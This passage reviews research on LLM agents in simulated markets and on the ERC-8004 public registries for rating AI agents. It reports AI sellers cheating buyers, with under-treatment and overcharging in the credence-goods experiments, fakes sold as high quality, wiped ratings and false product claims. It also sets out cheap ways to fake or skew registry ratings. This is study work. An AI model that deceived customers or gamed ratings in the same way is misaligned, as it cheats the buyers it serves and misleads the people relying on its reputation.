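Erlei and Meub used GPT-5.1 for every agent and ran 15 markets of 16 rounds in each condition. In some markets they shuffled the sellers' labels every round, so buyers couldn't recognise individual sellers. In others the labels stayed the same, and buyers could review their own past dealings with each seller. Erlei and Meub call this reputation, as Dulleck and colleagues did, but buyers never learned how a seller had treated anyone else. This setup therefore allows direct reciprocity but not indirect reciprocity, and no agent saw a score.

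They also changed one line of the prompt. Some sellers were told that their only objective was to maximise their own payoff, some that they cared only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, and some that their only objective was to maximise the two players' total payoff. Others were given no goal. The table shows each rate first without reputation, then with it.

| Sellers | Buyers who bought | Big problems under-treated | Overcharging |
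|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% → 85% | 73% → 64% | 79% → 62% |
| AI, no stated goal | 77% → 88% | 100% → 87% | 62% → 100% |
| AI, own payoff | 67% → 78% | 100% → 100% | 99% → 95% |
| AI, fairness | 100% → 99% | 2% → 5% | 4% → 21% |
| AI, total payoff | 100% → 100% | 6% → 3% | 7% → 7% |

Reputation reduced under-treatment by at most 13 percentage points among AI sellers, and had no effect on sellers maximising their own payoff. Replacing that goal with fairness or maximising the total payoff reduced under-treatment by 94 points or more.

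The effects of reputation were also inconsistent. Overcharging seems to have risen sharply among sellers with no stated goal, but the table counts only the buyers they served. Sellers also had to say how they would treat every potential buyer, and by that measure reputation reduced overcharging by about 2 points. Fairness-minded sellers planned about 22 points more over-treatment when buyers could recognise them, but this effect reversed when the rules made sellers charge for the treatment they gave.

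Among people, reputation reduced under-treatment by 9 points and overcharging by 17. Human sellers also varied much more than AI sellers. In the simplest version of the human experiment, with no reputation and no choice of seller, 13 of 48 sellers always gave the cheap treatment at the high price, while about a quarter always gave the right treatment. The AI sellers in each market shared one model and one goal, so it isn't surprising that either nearly all of them cheated or nearly none did.

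### An apparent effect on income

Erlei and Meub report that reputation reduced total income from about $15.2 to $9.8 a round when sellers maximised their own payoff, and raised it from $14.6 to $20.2 when they had no stated goal. Both differences are highly significant, but luck probably explains much of them.

Sellers maximising their own payoff under-treated every big problem, so they solved a problem only if it was small. The buyers' published earnings imply that about 69 per cent of the problems these sellers treated were small without reputation, and 47 per cent with it. If half had been small in both cases, total income would have been about $10.1 without reputation and $10.8 with it, a slight increase instead of a large fall. For sellers with no stated goal, the same correction gives $10.7 and $12.7, a gain about a third as large as the one reported. The human results do not need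 this correction, because close to half of the problems were small in each condition.

The fraud rates are better evidence, because the mix of big and small problems affects them much less.

### Buyers who look at the price

When the game lasted one round, sellers with no stated goal or a selfish one always planned to cheat, and no buyer bought from them. In the longer game, sellers cut their prices and most buyers soon started buying. With selfish sellers, almost every buyer took part from the fourth round onward, although the sellers were still cheating.

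If a seller always gives the cheap treatment and charges the high price, p, the buyer earns 5 − p on average, so buying is better than staying out only if p is at most 3.4. Buyers paid selfish sellers about 4. Buyers who could recognise sellers earned an average of 0.87 a round, roughly half of what they would have earned by never buying.

These buyers had the evidence they needed to punish sellers who cheated. After an under-treatment, a buyer's history showed the loss and, when sellers had fixed labels, which seller had caused it. Instead, buyers seem to have chosen the cheapest seller. Each seller with any customers served about three buyers at a time, compared with 1.5 in the human markets.

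### Ratings that cost nobody a sale

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated a market for an ordinary product, whose quality buyers discover after paying. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all using GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. A high-quality item cost $4 to make, sold for $8 and was worth $12 to the buyer. A low-quality item cost $2, sold for $3 and was worth $4. A seller who advertised a low-quality item as high-quality earned $6, compared with $4 for selling a real high-quality item, and the buyer lost $4. Buyers gave each purchase a thumbs up or down, and everyone could see each seller's totals after a delay.

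Sellers were told that their sole objective was profit. With a production budget of $18 a round, a seller could make four good items and earn $16, or nine fakes and earn $54. But fakes made up only about 13 per cent of the items sold in the main comparison, and 26 per cent of those listed in another set of runs. Lei and colleagues correctly emphasise that agents exploited the rating system without being told to, but the agents were also much more honest than they had financial reason to be.

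According to the prompt, a higher rating might attract more buyers, so some sellers may have been protecting their ratings. But buyers bought every item on offer in every run, so no seller lost a sale because of a bad rating. Lei and colleagues had no market without ratings, so we can't tell how much of the sellers' honesty was due to the ratings.

That was more reasonable than it sounds, because buyers had plenty of money and an item advertised as high-quality is worth buying if the claim is more likely true than false. In the main comparison, about 83 per cent of these claims were true. But buyers also bought everything from the worst-rated sellers. Selling four good items would have been more profitable than selling nine fakes only if buyers had left at least five of the fakes unsold.

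Sellers could also wipe their ratings and start again, and they did so about once each per run. When Lei and colleagues asked what they would do with a badly damaged reputation, sellers chose a new identity 63 per cent of the time. All of them said they would sell low-quality goods in a final round, though this is not fraud if the seller advertises the goods honestly. These answers are weaker evidence than the restarts, because the questions offered only two options, one of which spelled out the opportunistic plan.

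In a second market, sellers could guarantee an item by staking a deposit, which was $8 for an item advertised as high-quality. A buyer who received a fake could pay $1 to claim the deposit. Fakes fell from about 46 to 14 per run, and sales of genuine high-quality items rose from 216 to 365.

It isn't obvious why this worked so well. A selfish seller could have sold fakes without the guarantee, since buyers bought everything anyway. The published profits also imply that each remaining fake earned its seller the full $6, so no seller lost a deposit. The sellers may have responded more to the warning about penalties in their prompts than to any penalty they experienced.

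### Merchants who see their own stars

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), software calculated sales from the appeal of a product listing and the merchant's rating. A low rating therefore always reduced sales, which removed the problem of inattentive buyers. The AI merchants saw their own rating of up to five stars and rewrote a listing each round to maximise long-run sales. They could add false claims, such as that a product was waterproof.

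The platform couldn't check the claims and had to rely on complaints. It used this rule:

Loss of reputation = c × (1 + 3.6r) × (D − 0.075)

Here D is the share of buyers who complain, r is the merchant's current reputation from 0 to 1, and c scales the penalty. If D is below 0.075, the merchant loses nothing, because even satisfied buyers sometimes complain by mistake. The penalty grows with r because buyers scrutinise a trusted merchant less, so each complaint may reflect more deception. If 12 per cent of buyers complain, a five-star merchant loses 0.207c and a 2.5-star merchant loses 0.126c. Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91 per cent under a strong flat penalty.

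But lower star ratings alone had almost no effect on merchants' false claims in the main test, which covered Gemma 3, Llama 3.3, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even when a line in every prompt explained that false claims bring complaints and lower sales, about half of the claims that merchants added were still false.

False claims fell sharply only when Yang and colleagues added a note to the prompt after a merchant's rating dropped. In it, they told the merchant that its latest change was hurting its sales and that it should reverse that change. If the note appeared only once, the false claims returned when the rating recovered. If it stayed in the prompt, the share of added claims that were false fell by about 60 percentage points for Gemma and Llama, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two models.

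Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interested honesty, since merchants kept lying when it did them no harm. They also gave some penalised merchants a neutral note at the same moments, which had no effect, so not just any reminder would have worked. But the merchants may still have been just following an instruction, because the note that worked told them what had caused the fall in their ratings and what to do about it. To test whether merchants were learning or obeying, Yang and colleagues would need to give that note to merchants whose ratings hadn't fallen.

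### What buying agents pay attention to

Yang and colleagues also asked the four models to choose between an honest listing and one padded with false features. The models chose the padded listing at least 80 per cent of the time. They saw no ratings and could not tell that the features were false, so a careful human might have made the same choice.

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market in which twelve buyers saw ratings for twelve sellers. Each seller's rating was the share of its last ten votes that were positive. One operator ran several of the sellers as Sybil identities and advertised poor cars as good ones. Honest sellers had almost perfect ratings, while the fraudulent sellers' ratings fell to between 0.4 and 0.5.

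Karten and colleagues found that buyers didn't use this gap systematically. Still, when nine of the twelve sellers were fraudulent, those nine received only 10 to 17 per cent of the revenue, so buyers must have avoided many bad deals, perhaps by looking at prices and descriptions. With six fraudulent sellers, prompting buyers to check the rating and price against the description cut the fraudulent sellers' share of revenue by about 30 per cent. The market's rules also helped the fraudster, who could replace any identity rated below 0.3 with a new one that started at 0.8.

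Some buying agents also believe what sellers say about their own reputations. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a Microsoft simulation by Bansal, Hua and colleagues, agents ordered meals and hired contractors for their users. Some businesses put invented awards or customer reviews in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted these, but GPT-4o and two smaller open models paid the dishonest businesses more. The market kept no record of past sales, so buyers had nothing to check the claims against.

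In the same simulation, every model favoured the first offer it received, accepting it 60 to 100 per cent of the time, and rarely chose the third. This is a more basic obstacle to ratings, because a rating can't guide an agent that doesn't compare offers. A marketplace could instead use ratings to decide which sellers may make an offer, though Bansal and colleagues didn't test that.

### Whether honesty pays

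AI agents can punish cheats, as they did in the games run by Tewolde and colleagues. But those agents saw little besides their partner's record and the payoffs, while a buyer in a market also has to consider prices, descriptions and competing offers. None of the market simulations shows that buying agents would punish a badly rated seller enough to make honesty more profitable than cheating.

Buyers who chase low prices can even make honesty unprofitable. In the credence-goods market, treating every problem properly costs a seller 4 on average, and buyers paid the selfish sellers about that much. An honest seller would have earned nothing at that price, while a cheat earned 2 per customer. The threat of losing future customers deters cheating only if honest sales to them would be profitable. Human buyers paid between 5.35 and 5.80 in the equivalent markets, which left an honest seller a reasonable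 margin.

Dulleck and colleagues show that even selfish traders could do better if buyers can recognise sellers and choose among them. In one possible equilibrium, some sellers charge 5 during the first nine rounds and provide the right treatment often enough to attract buyers, who return to sellers who treat them well. This equilibrium requires buyers to pay more for a seller who has treated them well, but the AI buyers showed little sign of doing so.

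Changing what an agent is trying to achieve may be much more effective than forbidding it to lie along the way. In the credence-goods market, a single line about fairness almost eliminated under-treatment by sellers who had no other goal. Yang and colleagues told merchants to claim only genuine features but also to beat their competitors, and under competitive pressure the merchants still made false claims 63 to 80 per cent of the time. The models and tasks also differed, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference.

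But buyers can't see a seller's instructions, and the operator who writes them may lose money by making the seller fair. Without rules on what sellers could charge, fair sellers earned between 0 and 0.93 a round, while selfish ones earned 1.31 to 1.57. Sellers who maximised the total payoff made a loss. When sellers had to charge for the treatment they actually gave, fair sellers earned the most, at 0.85 to 1.15 a round.

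Even that result might not hold in a market with both selfish and fair sellers, because all four sellers always had the same goal. At the fair sellers' prices without reputation, the cheap treatment earned about 2.2 and the expensive one about 0.4. A selfish seller who matched those prices and gave everyone the cheap treatment would make about 2.2 per customer, while the fair sellers would average about 1.3 if they always gave customers the treatment they needed. The fair sellers could earn more in the long run only if the selfish seller's customers noticed that their problems hadn't been solved and went elsewhere.

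## Public rating registries for AI agents

In the market that Lei and colleagues simulated, every rating came from an agent that had bought something. ERC-8004, the first widely adopted standard for publicly registering AI agents, lets almost anyone rate any agent, even if the two have never dealt with each other.

### What the registries hold

ERC-8004 runs on blockchains, public ledgers that many computers keep jointly so that no single company can delete an entry. It went live on Ethereum on January 29, 2026, and within days on two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base. The standard defines three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services. The reputation registry holds ratings. The validation registry is meant for independent checks of an agent's work, such as rerunning a job, but nobody had used it on these three blockchains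 by mid-May 2026.

A rating consists of the agent's number, the rater's address, a score and up to two labels, such as "uptime" or "quality". An address is an account on the blockchain, and one person can create as many as they like. The rater can also link to a longer file that names the task and includes proof of payment. Raters can withdraw a rating, but it stays visible. The software averages whichever ratings a client selects instead of storing an overall score, so two clients can get different scores for the same agent.

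Anyone can rate an agent except its owner and those the owner has authorised to operate it. An early draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) also required an agent to authorise each client before the client could rate it, but the version now in use does not. That requirement would have blocked ratings from hostile strangers, although a dishonest owner could still have authorised fake customers.

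An agent's identity is a token that its owner can sell. When the token is sold, the payment address resets but the ratings stay. A careful client could look up the transfer on the ledger and discount the older ratings, but if the owner keeps the token and replaces the model behind it, the ledger may not record the change.

### Agents with nothing to sell

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on the three blockchains up to May 13, 2026.

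| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Addresses that left ratings | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,000 registered agents had a valid file listing a service. Xiong and colleagues call these services "live" in their summary, but they counted any service a file declared, so fewer may have worked. More than half of the agents on Ethereum had no file. Most agents on BNB Smart Chain had one, but tens of thousands shared the same one-line description of a trading agent.

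Some empty entries are harmless, because people may reserve an identity before they build the agent. The many ratings on empty entries are harder to explain. Figures from Xiong and colleagues imply that only about 15 per cent of rated agents had a valid file listing a service. On Base, 41 per cent of rated agents had no file. Some of these agents may have offered services without listing them, or removed their files later, but many of the ratings probably don't describe a purchase.

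### Scores without units

The standard lets raters use any scale. Some give marks out of 5 or 100, some use 1 for yes and 0 for no, and others record an agent's revenue in dollars. This flexibility is deliberate, but it makes an average across scales meaningless. An agent with a 1 for being reachable and a 100 for quality would average 50.5, even though both ratings are the highest possible.

Clients can select ratings by label, but this only partly solves the problem. On Ethereum, the 19 ratings labelled "review" had a median of 4, but a quarter were 86 or higher, so some raters apparently scored out of 5 and others out of 100. On Base, all 2,946 ratings labelled "trade" were 0.

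An agent's scores also differ between blockchains. Xiong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.05 between the two scores of 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and of 0.14 for 28 agents rated on both Ethereum and Base. Neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

A buyer can't assume that an agent with a good score on one blockchain will have a good score on another. This doesn't prove that the scores are worthless, though. Nearly all of the 159 agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, which leaves little variation to correlate with scores elsewhere, and raters on different blockchains tend to measure different things. Owners also declare for themselves which agents on different blockchains are the same, and no one checks.

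### Who writes the ratings

A new address can't pay transaction fees until someone sends it a little currency. Xiong and colleagues traced the first payment into each reviewer's address. If several reviewers' money led back to the same source, they flagged those reviewers as probable Sybil identities and removed their ratings.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
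| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

These figures may count unrelated reviewers as one group, because a currency exchange can send money to thousands of customers from one address and Xiong and colleagues don't describe excluding exchanges. They call the groups "candidate" campaigns and don't estimate how often the method is wrong. The method can also miss fake reviewers, because it ignores first payments from smart contracts, which are programs running on the blockchain.

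Reviewers' behaviour is often stronger evidence that they are not independent than the source of their money. On BNB Smart Chain, one source funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the total there. Nearly three-quarters of those ratings were exactly 70. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 addresses. Each gave a perfect 100 to ten agents, and 79 of them then made no further transactions. The addresses are very unlikely to have belonged to 80 independent customers.

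Coordinated ratings aren't always favorable, or even dishonest. For example, a company that tests whether agents respond could reasonably use several addresses. Among agents rated by both flagged and unflagged reviewers, the flagged reviewers raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum, as self-promotion would. They lowered it by about 9 points on BNB Smart Chain and made almost no difference on Base. The "Sybil" label is therefore a better guide to who probably controls the addresses than to that person's or company's motives. A buyer would still be wrong to count 20 such reviewers as 20 separate opinions.

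### What it costs to change a score

Raters pay only the transaction fee. The median fee per rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base.

A single rating can ruin an agent's average because the software accepts enormous positive or negative numbers. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

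Limiting scores to between 0 and 100 would stop this particular attack, but it would still be cheap to inflate a score. To raise an average from m to a target t, an agent with n ratings needs this many new ratings of 100:

n × (t − m) / (100 − t)

An agent with four ratings averaging 80 needs four more ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90, which would cost about one cent on Base. Xiong and colleagues found that, among ratings that appear to use a 100-point scale, the median agent needed only one more rating to reach 90. They recommend using the median rating as the score, because a single extreme rating can't control it. But rated agents had only two to seven ratings on average, so a few fake ones could control the median too.

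The amounts at stake were also small. Among agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could identify, the median agent had received 70 cents in total. Although that is 259 times the cost of a rating, such a small sum suggests that most people who faked ratings weren't doing so to steal from customers.

### The count in September

An updated version of the survey *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counted 530,266 registrations and 505,567 ratings on 16 blockchains up to September 1, 2026. The ratings came from 21,872 addresses, an average of 23 each. One address wrote every rating on the Gnosis blockchain.

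Nearly all of the growth in ratings was on Base, which had about 460,000 by September, almost four times as many as in May. If the two studies' counts are comparable, the number of registered agents on BNB Smart Chain rose by more than 230,000, to 324,450, but the number of ratings rose by only 182, to 29,626.

Some people may be registering agents to get free tokens, which could help explain why there is so much activity with so little trade. On BNB Smart Chain, most addresses registered only one agent. Shen and colleagues think this fits people using many addresses to qualify for the tokens that blockchain projects sometimes give to early users. They don't test whether the same motive explains the ratings.

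There may also have been few purchases to rate. Shen and colleagues examined payments on Base that used x402, a system that lets software pay for a web request. One widely used payment program had handled 432,913 payments worth only $130,171, with a median of about a tenth of a cent. Most of that money moved on a single day, when accounts were largely passing the same dollars to one another. Other x402 payments don't go through this program, so total trade was larger by an unclear amount.

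### Information and cooperation

The best test of a rating is whether it predicts what the agent does next, as complaints about eBay sellers did. Neither study of ERC-8004 compares an agent's score with its later conduct, so the evidence is indirect. The scores have no common unit, few ratings come with evidence of a transaction, and a small number of people may control most of the reviewers, so the overall average is probably of little use to a buyer, though some individual raters may be reliable.

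The registry data can't show whether agents cooperate more because of their scores. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar agents with and without a displayed score and observe how they treat their customers. Xiong and colleagues leave the effects of manipulated scores to future work. It is also unclear how many buying agents check the registry. An agent might behave well in case buyers do check, as second movers did in the experiment by Duffy and colleagues.

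The results also don't count against displayed scores in general, because they come from a system in which anyone can post any number for less than the price of a stamp. A marketplace that verified which company ran each agent and accepted ratings only from paying customers could produce far better information.

### Proof of payment

The obvious fix is to accept a rating only if the rater has paid the agent. ERC-8004 has an optional field for proof of payment, but the software doesn't check what raters enter. At most 0.6 per cent of ratings on any of the three blockchains included a proof. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6 per cent of the ratings with a declared proof, the same share as for ratings with no evidence.

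Xiong and colleagues also checked whether reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of payment that x402 uses, and only 6.2 per cent had. Some of the rest may still have been customers who used a free service or paid in another way. But requiring an x402 payment would have excluded at least 95 per cent of the registry's ratings.

A proper check would confirm that the rater had paid the rated agent's address before leaving the rating. This is difficult when payments go through a shared account. Of 669 ratings on Base that included an x402 payment reference, 668 pointed to a single account that holds customers' money until a job is finished. Each payment was real but didn't show which registered agent the money was for. In the *ERC-8004* discussion thread on the Ethereum Magicians forum, a developer raises a similar problem with companies that let a custodian sign their payments. The payment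 history builds up under the custodian's key, so a company may lose it by changing custodians.

Requiring verified payments doesn't stop an operator from buying from itself, as Resnick and colleagues did on eBay. The operator gets the money back, so each fake review costs only the transaction fees and any marketplace commission. Weighting reviews by payment size therefore doesn't help much.

Proof of payment should work better against false complaints than against false praise, because someone attacking a rival would have to buy from them and wouldn't get the money back. Xiong and colleagues suggest countering false praise by treating all reviewers with the same source of funds as one reviewer. That could catch many of today's fake reviewers, but operators who know the rule can fund their addresses from different sources.

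### Separate scores for separate tasks

A rating from a real customer can still mislead a buyer who wants a different service. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes keeping a separate record for each type of work and giving more weight to thoroughly checked results.

The AgentReputation paper gives the example of a buyer who needs a security audit for a program that controls $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging jobs with a 92 per cent success rate, but only ten security jobs, all checked by automated scanners. Another has done far less debugging but has completed 30 security jobs with an 85 per cent success rate, all checked by human experts. A single score would probably favour the first agent. Under AgentReputation, the buyer ignores the debugging record and chooses the second, or asks the first for a larger deposit.

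In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, an agent's honesty varied greatly between games, which supports keeping a separate record for each task. But each separate record contains less evidence. An 85 per cent success rate over 30 jobs is compatible with a true rate between about 68 and 94 per cent. Most agents in the public registries have far fewer than 30 ratings, and dividing those by task would often leave a buyer with one rating or none for the task they need.

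Someone also has to decide which jobs are similar enough to share a record and which checks deserve more weight. Chishti and colleagues say there is no standard way to do either. Their system depends on checkers who don't collude with the agents, and they suggest assigning checkers at random to make collusion harder. AgentReputation is only a design so far, so nobody knows how well buyers would use it.

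### Limits on the money at risk

In *AgentValve*, Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) accept that people will fake ratings and try to limit how much a buyer can lose as a result.

In AgentValve, each agent can trust another up to a limited amount of money. Suppose Ann's agent trusts Bob's for up to $10, and Bob's trusts a seller for up to $10. Ann's agent can then pay the seller $6, even though the two have never dealt with each other. The seller receives the $6 at once, and AgentValve reserves $6 of each $10 limit so that no other payment can use it.

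What happens next depends on Ann's report:

- **She is satisfied:** the reserved trust becomes available again, and Ann's agent gains a direct link to the seller worth $6.
- **She complains:** both links permanently lose $6 of trust. Bob doesn't lose any money.
- **She says nothing before the deadline:** the reserved trust becomes available again, but no new link forms.

However many fake customers praise a seller, an honest buyer's payment has to cross a link from an honest agent to the seller's group. If those links total $20, honest buyers can have at most $20 at risk at any one time. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, this limit stayed the same when they added as many as 10,000 fake identities. When they based the limit on the number of good ratings instead, it grew in proportion to the number of fakes.

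A newcomer has no links, so it pays a non-refundable fee to one of a few agents that the system trusts from the start. A $10 fee buys $10 of trust, so a seller who cheats immediately gains nothing. This protection weakens after one honest $10 sale to a new customer, because the original $10 of trust is available again and the customer's own link adds another $10. The seller could then cheat buyers out of $20, twice its fee, so only the prospect of future sales would keep it honest.

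AgentValve also blocks many honest payments. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 accounts from real Ethereum transactions and tried to send 100 payments of up to about $12. Even with the loosest limits they tested, half the payments failed, mostly because the links couldn't carry enough money. On a larger, denser artificial network, almost all payments succeeded. Approving a simple payment would cost roughly 4 to 21 cents on Ethereum, which is reasonable for a $12 purchase but at least 30 times the median x402 payment that Shen and colleagues measured on Base.

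Malicious buyers can also destroy trust between honest agents by complaining about good service. If routes have at most ten links, these buyers can destroy at most $9 of trust for each dollar they have paid to honest sellers.

The system depends on the starting agents being honest and on buyers noticing when something has gone wrong. Buyers have difficulty noticing problems with credence goods such as car repairs. If the buyer doesn't complain before the deadline, the seller's trust becomes available again and the seller can repeat the fraud. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their limit applies to the money at risk at any one moment, not to total losses over time.
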